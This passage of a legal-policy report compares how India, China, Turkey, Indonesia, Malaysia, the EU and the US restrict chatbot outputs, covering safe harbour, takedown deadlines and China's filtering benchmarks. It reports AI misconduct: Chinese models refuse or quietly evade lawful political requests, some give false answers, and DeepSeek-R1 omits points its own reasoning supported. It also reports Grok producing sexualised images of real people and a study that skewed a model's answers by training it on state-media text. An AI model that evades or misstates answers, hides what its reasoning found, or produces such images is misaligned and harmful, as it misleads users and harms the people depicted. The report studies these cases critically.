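X's first reply reportedly did not satisfy MeitY. The company later admitted failures and said it had taken down the offending content. In mid-January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Several other governments were pressing X at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of this was due to the Indian letter.

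The episode is the clearest Indian example of a government using safe harbour to obtain output filtering. It was also an unusually favourable case for the ministry, because the images were unlawful in many countries and few people defended them. Grok also sits inside a social network, so losing immunity would have exposed X to liability for hundreds of millions of other people's posts.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic content

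MeitY published amendments to the IT Rules on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later. They apply to "synthetically generated information", which means artificial audio, images or video that appear real and that people would probably take for a real person or event. The definition excludes routine editing, such as adjusting brightness or adding subtitles. It also excludes written text, which MeitY confirmed in published answers, according to Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* (2026).

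The new duties apply to intermediaries whose services let people create such material. The final version also covers services that let people publish or share it, which could include messaging apps and cloud storage. All of them must use "reasonable and appropriate technical measures", including automated tools, to stop users from making or sharing four kinds of synthetic content:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images without consent, and other obscene or privacy-invading content
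- false documents and false electronic records
- material about making or obtaining explosives, arms or ammunition
- depictions of a person or event that are false and likely to deceive

Services must label other synthetic content clearly and, where feasible, embed permanent data that identifies its source.

This is a legal duty to filter AI outputs, and it applies without an order and before any official has seen the material. The last category is also wider than anything in Section 69A, because it would cover a fake video of a film premiere even if the video had no connection with public order.

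In the border clash example, the service would have to refuse a request for a realistic video of Indian soldiers surrendering an outpost if no surrender had taken place. If one had, the video might be lawful with a label, so the company would first have to find out what had happened. But if the user asked in writing whether India had lost the outpost, the duty would not apply to the written answer, which is the kind of output that a government worried about political answers would probably care about most.

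*Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (Nanda, 2026) criticises the last category because it requires no proof of harm. Satire and artistic re-enactment often look realistic, and a company that cannot tell whether a clip would deceive people has a reason to block it. This concern seems fair, although the words "likely to deceive" should protect an obvious parody. The word "reasonable" also gives companies some protection, since a filter that sometimes fails does not automatically break the rule.

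The amendments shortened several deadlines as well:

| What the company must do | Before | Since 20 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Act on a court order or takedown notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove nude, sexual or morphed images after the person shown complains | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve certain other requests for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Resolve general complaints | 15 days | 7 days |

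Nanda argues that a company can meet a three-hour deadline only if it already monitors what people post. Three hours is also too short to build a careful classifier, which an AI provider would need if a notice required more than removing one published reply.

Under the rules, companies also keep safe harbour when they remove content. Companies needed this assurance because filtering can look like selecting or modifying content, which would break the conditions in Section 79. Nanda doubts that a rule can guarantee this if the Act suggests otherwise. The assurance may not help AI providers, because their own outputs may never have qualified for safe harbour.

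### The two routes compared

The second route combines takedown notices for particular posts with ongoing due-diligence duties. The table lists them separately because they differ greatly in how well they suit AI services.

| | Blocking order | Takedown notice | Due-diligence duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounds | The short list in Section 69A | Unlawful acts, including defamation and obscenity | Whatever the IT Rules list |
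| Who decides | MeitY | Authorised central, state and police officers | The company, applying the rule |
| Checks | A committee of officials, afterwards in emergencies | The sender's reasons and a monthly review | None for individual refusals |
| Secrecy | Rule 16 keeps orders confidential | No equivalent of Rule 16, but users often learn little | The rules are public, but the filters need not be |
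| Penalty | Up to seven years in prison and a fine | Loss of safe harbour for the material | Possible loss of safe harbour |
| Fit with AI | Uncertain for answers not yet written | Poor, because a notice names existing material | Good for images, audio and video, but text falls outside the 2026 duty |

Takedown notices have been less open than the law allows. Surya and Usmani report that a right-to-information request about Sahyog notices went unanswered, and that only one police station replied to the questions they sent to the Delhi police.

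The duty to block copies also fits chatbots poorly. It applies only to large social networks and only to identical content, whereas a chatbot usually words its answer differently each time.

### Whether a company can refuse

In the Karnataka case, the government's lawyers argued that a takedown notice differs from a blocking order because a company may ignore the notice, keep the post up and defend it in court. Krishnan made a similar point when he told departments that courts have the final decision under Section 79. On this view, Parliament can reasonably attach conditions to safe harbour because it is a benefit offered to companies, and newspapers have no such protection for what they print.

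Iyer calls the notices "de facto orders". Keeping a user's post up exposes a platform to legal risk, whereas removing it risks only a complaint from the user. The platform also has three hours to decide. Iyer relays reports that Meta has connected its systems directly to Sahyog and processes removals without any employee reading the notice. If so, nobody at Meta decides whether to remove a post, which the government describes as the platform's choice.

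The government's fact-checking unit replied that Meta itself had asked for the connection in 2025. If that date is right, the three-hour deadline came later and cannot have been Meta's original reason for asking. But the deadline gives Meta a strong reason to keep the connection.

Large companies probably have more freedom than they use. Spending ten minutes reviewing each of the 298,000 URLs would take about 50,000 hours, or roughly sixty full-time staff for five months across all platforms. Night shifts and India's many languages would raise that number considerably, but Meta and Google could still afford it. A small company would not have the money for this, so it would have to remove nearly everything or risk being sued.

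The legal risk of refusing a notice is also unclear. Section 79(3)(b) removes protection for the material in the notice, and the resulting liability for a single cartoon might be very small. However, the three-hour deadline is part of the IT Rules, and Rule 7 withdraws safe harbour from an intermediary that fails to observe them. The government could argue that a company that keeps refusing has lost its immunity for everything on its site, and a social network could hardly operate without that immunity.

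X and Google host enormous amounts of other people's content, so a threat to their safe harbour also gives officials influence over Grok and Gemini. A company that offers only a chatbot may have no safe harbour to lose. It would still have a reason to filter unlawful answers, since somebody could sue over them, but Section 79 would give it no reason to suppress an accurate and lawful answer about the border. Officials would have to use Section 69A to suppress that answer.

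## How other governments restrict AI answers

India is not publicly known to have ordered an AI provider to suppress an answer, but several other governments have openly restricted chatbot answers. China has the most extensive controls. It makes providers filter whole subjects before launch, so it does not depend on orders about particular answers. Turkey has blocked individual Grok replies, much as India blocks posts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok entirely until X changed it. In Europe and the United States, a secret order to filter a class of answers would face legal limits that Section 69A lacks.

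### China's rules for AI providers

On 10 July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's main internet regulator, and six other agencies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2023). The rules apply to AI services offered to the public in mainland China and took effect that August. Article 4 requires these services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism, endangers national security, harms the nation's image or undermines social stability. Some of these grounds resemble those in Section 69A, but the Indian law has no ground comparable to harming the nation's image.

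Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of what its service generates. Indian courts, by contrast, have not yet decided whether a chatbot company is an intermediary or an originator. Article 14 also directly covers future answers. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report the matter to the authorities.

Article 17 of China's generative AI rules requires a service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before launch. *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*, a paper from the Central European Institute of Asian Studies (CEIAS), reports that 611 AI services and 306 apps had completed registration by November 2025. In a March 2024 advisory, India's IT ministry (MeitY) also asked companies to get permission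 for some AI models, but it dropped that request within two weeks.

### The 2025 security standard

A national standard, in force since 1 November 2025, turns these broad prohibitions into tests that a provider can run. DeepSeek, Baidu and Alibaba Cloud were among the organisations that drafted it. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) lists 31 risks, from subversion and "false and harmful information" to age discrimination and copyright infringement. Its main benchmarks are:

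| What the provider prepares or tests | Benchmark |
|---|---|
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 entries, updated at least weekly |
| Questions for testing the model's answers | At least 2,000, updated at least monthly |
| Share of answers free of all 31 risks | At least 90% |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500, with a refusal rate of at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500, with a refusal rate of at most 5% |

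Only the 90% figure appears in the standard's main text. The others come from an appendix marked "for reference", and the standard itself is only recommended. But its introduction says it supports registration, so a company that wants to launch has a strong reason to meet all the figures. Georgetown University's CSET, which published the English translation, doubts that China can enforce the stricter parts while its AI companies compete so hard.

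Chinese providers write the keyword lists and the questions themselves. The appendix sets minimums of 200 keywords for each of eight mostly political risks and 100 for each of nine kinds of discrimination. These minimums account for 2,500 of the 10,000 entries, and companies can distribute the rest as they choose. If a border clash broke out, a provider would be expected to update its list within a week, even if no official had told it what to add.

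Unlike Section 69A, the standard discourages over-blocking. Testers draw at least 300 questions from a set the model should refuse and at least 300 from a set it should answer, which includes questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". With exactly 300 from each, a model passes if it refuses at least 285 of the forbidden questions and no more than 15 of the permitted ones. A model that refused to discuss Chinese history at all would fail. The safeguard is real but weak, because a company can fill the permitted set with questions that have safe official answers.

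The CAC also checks what companies do. From April to July 2025, it ran a campaign against the misuse of AI. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) quotes the CAC's report that companies including 360 had made their models more accurate at blocking politically sensitive and pornographic content.

### How often Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the topics from events censored on Chinese social media, Human Rights Watch reports, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked individually. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations. When asked in Chinese, ChatGLM refused 10% of the time, Ernie Bot 32%, DeepSeek about 36% and BaiChuan 60%. No American model refused more than 2.8% of the time.

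Some answers were false, which is worse than a refusal. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons technology. DeepSeek refused to give travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because nearby rock inscriptions praise Mao Zedong. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current products.

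*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.8 Max, on 72 requests for help with lawful, non-violent political activity. Each request came in three versions that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table gives the share of requests that the models refused in English.

| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
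|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi, for example, gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city. When the researchers asked about Chinese cities instead, it declined and directed the user to official channels.

The American models also refused more often when the request was about China, perhaps out of caution about the risk to the user. If the same caution affected the Chinese models equally, it would explain a little over a third of their 62-point gap. Something specific to the Chinese models must account for the rest.

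The Chinese models most often refused requests for help organising people. They refused 60% of these requests, compared with 33% of requests to express an opinion, and they refused 54% of requests to organise in support of the government. Earlier research on Chinese social media found a similar pattern, with censors tolerating a good deal of criticism but removing posts that could bring people together. The AI models restricted criticism more than those censors did, refusing 42% of requests that opposed the government without organising anyone. Three of the four models could correctly label such criticism as non-mobilising about 95% of the time, so they were capable of filtering more narrowly than they did. Liu and colleagues suggest that developers may block too much because the authorities punish them only for blocking too little.

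The models avoided the request without openly refusing it in 23% of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2% in English, so an audit in English would miss some of this avoidance.

In the study's broadest comparison, Chinese models seemed to single out political requests over other harmful requests more than American models did, but the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.24). The evidence from changing the city names is much stronger, because it compares each model with itself.

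### Separating filters from missing data

A model might fail to answer a question about a protest because its developer trained it to refuse, or because its training data barely mentioned the protest. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that some apparent refusals were statements that the model had no information about the politician it was asked about.

Pan and Xu compared languages to test whether missing training data explained the refusals. Decades of censorship have removed a lot of political material from the Chinese-language internet, so missing data should cause more refusals in Chinese than in English. The models did refuse more often in Chinese, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. The gap between the two groups of models was also smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. ChatGLM, the only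 Chinese model in the study released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least, though its academic origins may explain this. Pan and Xu do not claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals.

Missing data is a less likely explanation for the responses to the petition requests, because a model that can plan a petition in Canada does not need to know much about Shanghai to plan one there.

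Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared DeepSeek-R1's answers with the reasoning it writes out beforehand. They asked it to comment on 646 topics that Chinese authorities had censored. Only 12 produced an error or a blank reply. In another 72 cases, about 11%, the reasoning included keywords from the topic but the answer included none. These 72 cases are weaker evidence of suppression than they seem, because the keywords came from the question and the model could repeat them without knowing anything about the subject.

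A second, more informative test gave R1's reasoning to a related model, DeepSeek-V3, and compared V3's answer with R1's. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared only in V3's answer. Some of this probably reflects the two models' different styles, but it suggests that R1 often left out points that its reasoning supported.

*R1dacted* (2025) compared the same two models directly and found that V3 censored only about 13% of 10,030 prompts that R1 had censored. V3 had contributed to R1's training, so R1 probably had access to much of the same information. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compared the Chinese model Qwen2.5 before and after the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. The two versions differed sharply on topics sensitive in China, whereas two versions of the American model Llama 2 did not. This suggests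 that the later training caused the difference, but it doesn't show that anyone intended it.

These studies make it unlikely that missing data explains most of the refusals. However, data can also be left out deliberately. Under the 2025 standard, providers should not use any source if more than 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy", a category that includes the political risks the standard lists. If a model trained this way answers that it has no information about an event, that answer might be true.

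Governments can also influence answers by adding material to training data. In *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that about 3.1 million Chinese-language documents in a widely used training dataset, 1.64% of the total, matched state-coordinated media. They then gave a Llama 2 model extra training on such material. After 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's in nearly 80% of comparisons. A state with enough control over its press could therefore change a foreign model's answers without contacting the company that made it.

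### Turkey's orders against Grok's posts

Turkey has come closest to using a power like Section 69A on AI answers. On 9 July 2025 a criminal court in Ankara ordered the blocking of about 50 posts by Grok. Prosecutors said Grok had insulted President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, the republic's founder Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, and religious values. Such insults can carry up to four years in prison, according to The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025). A minister said Turkey had not banned Grok completely but would if necessary. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) describes the decision as the first official censorship of Grok anywhere.

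The court could make this order because Grok had published its replies on X, where each had its own web address. X removed some of the posts and hid others from users in Turkey, according to Bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok over 'national security' concerns*. Bianet traces the insults to a change in Grok's content filters that was later reversed. The reversal probably prevented far more insults than the court order did, since the order covered only existing posts.

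In September 2025 a Turkish court ordered Grok's whole X account blocked on grounds of national security and public order. X had not complied by August 2026, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Turkey blocks at least 12 Grok posts on national security grounds*. Blocking the account would have stopped users from getting public replies by mentioning Grok in a post, but they could still have used the chatbot built into X.

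The same article reports that courts blocked at least 12 Grok posts in four other cases between February 2025 and August 2026. If the first date is right, Turkey was censoring Grok five months before the order that news reports called the first. The posts concerned allegations such as fake diplomas, stock market manipulation, and a deputy minister's relative getting a public job without the required exam. These posts did not obviously threaten national security. The lawyer Faruk Çayır warned that preventing AI systems from answering on particular subjects could amount to preventive censorship. The known orders have not gone that far, since they cover existing posts or one account.

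### Indonesia's and Malaysia's blocks

Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January 2026 and Malaysia did so the next day, over the sexualised images that had also prompted MeitY's letter to X. By then, X had restricted public image generation to paying users. France's AI ambassador, Clara Chappaz, called the restriction a "scam", according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026). Before Malaysia's block, its communications regulator had sent X notices and complained that the company was relying on users to report abuse instead of fixing the tool.

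Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, after X added safeguards. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X committed in writing to preventing misuse, but warned that it would restore the block if X broke its promises. Both governments cut off the service, said publicly what was wrong with it, and waited for X to install filters, so neither had to identify every unlawful image.

This seems to have worked better than Turkey's orders, although several governments, including India's, were pressing X at the same time. The images were also easy to block, because X could disable a type of photo editing without affecting ordinary questions. A government that blocked a chatbot over its account of a border clash would be demanding a much less precise filter, and would find it harder to explain publicly what it wanted removed.

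### A secret order under European law

The European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022 does not itself give officials a power to block content. It sets minimum requirements for orders that they issue under other laws. Under Article 9, an order to an intermediary must:

- state its legal basis and identify the authority that issued it
- explain why the content is illegal
- give enough information to locate the content, such as an exact web address
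- explain how the provider and the person who supplied the content can challenge the order

The provider must also tell that person about the order, either by the time it acts on the order or at a time the authority sets. An authority can therefore delay notice, for example to protect an investigation, but the Act has no equivalent to the open-ended secrecy of Rule 16. All but the smallest providers must publish yearly counts of the orders they receive, by country and type of illegal content. A secret order to suppress every answer claiming that a country had lost an outpost would fail several of these requirements, including the need to show that the claim was illegal.

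Article 8 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits any general obligation on intermediaries to monitor what they transmit or store. The EU's Court of Justice considered a narrower duty in *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* in 2019, under an earlier law with a similar prohibition. A Facebook user had called the Austrian politician Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek a "corrupt oaf", among other things, and Austrian courts found the post defamatory. The Court of Justice held that a court could order Facebook to remove identical posts by anyone, and "equivalent" ones whose message was essentially unchanged. The order had to specify what to look for, such as the person's name and the offending content, so that Facebook could search automatically without assessing each post itself.

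This ruling is the best European precedent for output filtering, since a chatbot's reworded answer could count as equivalent to the original post. But a court had already found that post illegal. The limit on independent assessment would also cause trouble for most orders about a political claim, because someone has to judge whether each answer asserts, reports or denies the claim. An order against a short, defamatory sentence about a named person might comply with that limit, but one against "false accounts of the border clash" almost certainly would not.

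These protections apply only to intermediary services, so Europe also faces the problem of classifying chatbots. The Act defines hosting as storing information that a user has supplied, which is a poor description of a chatbot's own answers. If a chatbot falls outside the Act, its provider cannot rely on the ban on general monitoring and has to base its case on fundamental rights.

In March 2022 the EU banned the distribution of the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik, without listing individual articles. The EU's General Court upheld the ban that July and accepted that the urgency justified acting without hearing RT France first. European law therefore allows some broad restrictions to be imposed quickly. But the EU published the ban and its reasons, which allowed RT France to challenge it.

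Turkey is among the countries bound by the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights applied to website blocking in *Kharitonov v. Russia* (2020). Russian officials had blocked an IP address because of a site with cannabis-themed stories. Vladimir Kharitonov's site about electronic publishing shared the address, so Russians could not open it either, and nobody had notified him. The court found that Russia had violated his rights to free expression and to an effective remedy. It criticised Russian law for not requiring officials to consider the effect on other sites or to notify their owners.

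Lawful answers caught by an AI filter resemble Kharitonov's site, because they are suppressed only for being close to the real target. A state defending a secret filtering order would have to show that its law required officials to consider this over-blocking and allowed the people affected to challenge it. Secrecy would make the second requirement very difficult to meet. Users might be able to bring the case, since in *Cengiz and Others v. Turkey* the court accepted complaints about the blocking of YouTube from three academics who used it in their work. However, the academics knew about the block, and a chatbot's users might not know about a filter.

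### A secret order under American law

The US government has influenced AI companies without ordering them to suppress particular answers. A July 2025 executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models limited who could use them, not what they could output (Dey, Dastin and Thomas, *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026). In November 2026, two state attorneys general sued Elon Musk's companies, arguing that they harmed consumers by launching Grok without adequate safeguards (The Star, *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images*, 2026). The companies can respond to those claims in public court proceedings.

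A direct order to suppress a political claim would normally be a prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs. American courts presume such bans unconstitutional under the First Amendment. Officials might therefore prefer informal pressure, which the Supreme Court considered in *NRA v. Vullo* in 2024. The National Rifle Association alleged that Maria Vullo, New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers and banks to stop doing business with it because of its views on guns, and had offered one insurer leniency over unrelated violations if it complied. The Court unanimously held that the alleged conduct would violate the First Amendment, because officials may not coerce private companies into punishing or suppressing speech on the government's behalf.

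Officials may still criticise a company or try to persuade it. To tell persuasion from coercion, courts consider:

- the official's wording and tone
- whether the official has regulatory power over the company
- whether the company took the message as a threat
- whether the message mentioned consequences for refusing

MeitY's January 2026 letter to X, which threatened the company's safe harbour, would look coercive on most of these points. American officials could still defend a similar letter about sexual images of children, because the First Amendment does not protect such images. A letter about an account of a military defeat would be much harder to defend.

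*Vullo* would help less against secret pressure. A month later, in *Murthy v. Missouri*, the Court rejected a suit by states and social media users who said that federal officials had pushed platforms to remove posts. The plaintiffs had not shown that the government, rather than the platforms' own policies, was likely to harm them in the future. A chatbot user would find this even harder to show. Damages are also difficult to win. In July 2025, an appeals court held that Vullo was personally immune from the NRA's claim because the law had not been clear enough when she acted.

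In the United States, the FBI can demand certain customer records through national security letters and forbid the recipient to discuss them. A federal appeals court upheld this ban on disclosure in 2017, but only after applying the strictest standard of review and finding that recipients could get a prompt hearing before a judge. India's Rule 16 offers no comparable procedure. The letters also demand information rather than suppress it, so the ruling gives little support to a secret order to filter AI answers.

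All of this assumes that the First Amendment protects a chatbot's answers, which American courts have not resolved. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida considered a suit against Character Technologies by the mother of a boy who killed himself after long conversations with one of its chatbots. The company argued that the First Amendment barred the claims. The judge wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, which left the question open.

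Two days before the Florida ruling, a Georgia state court dismissed a radio host's defamation claim against OpenAI over a false answer by ChatGPT. The court applied the same constitutional rules on fault that protect newspapers, which makes more sense if ChatGPT's answers are a kind of speech. Companies can also argue that they express editorial choices when they decide how a model should answer. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), Justice Amy Coney Barrett doubted that this reasoning always applies when a company leaves the decisions to an AI system.

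If a chatbot's answers are the company's speech, a government order to suppress a category of them would almost always fail. If they are a product's output, a legislature could regulate them more like safety defects, and the main constitutional objection would come from users who wanted to read them.
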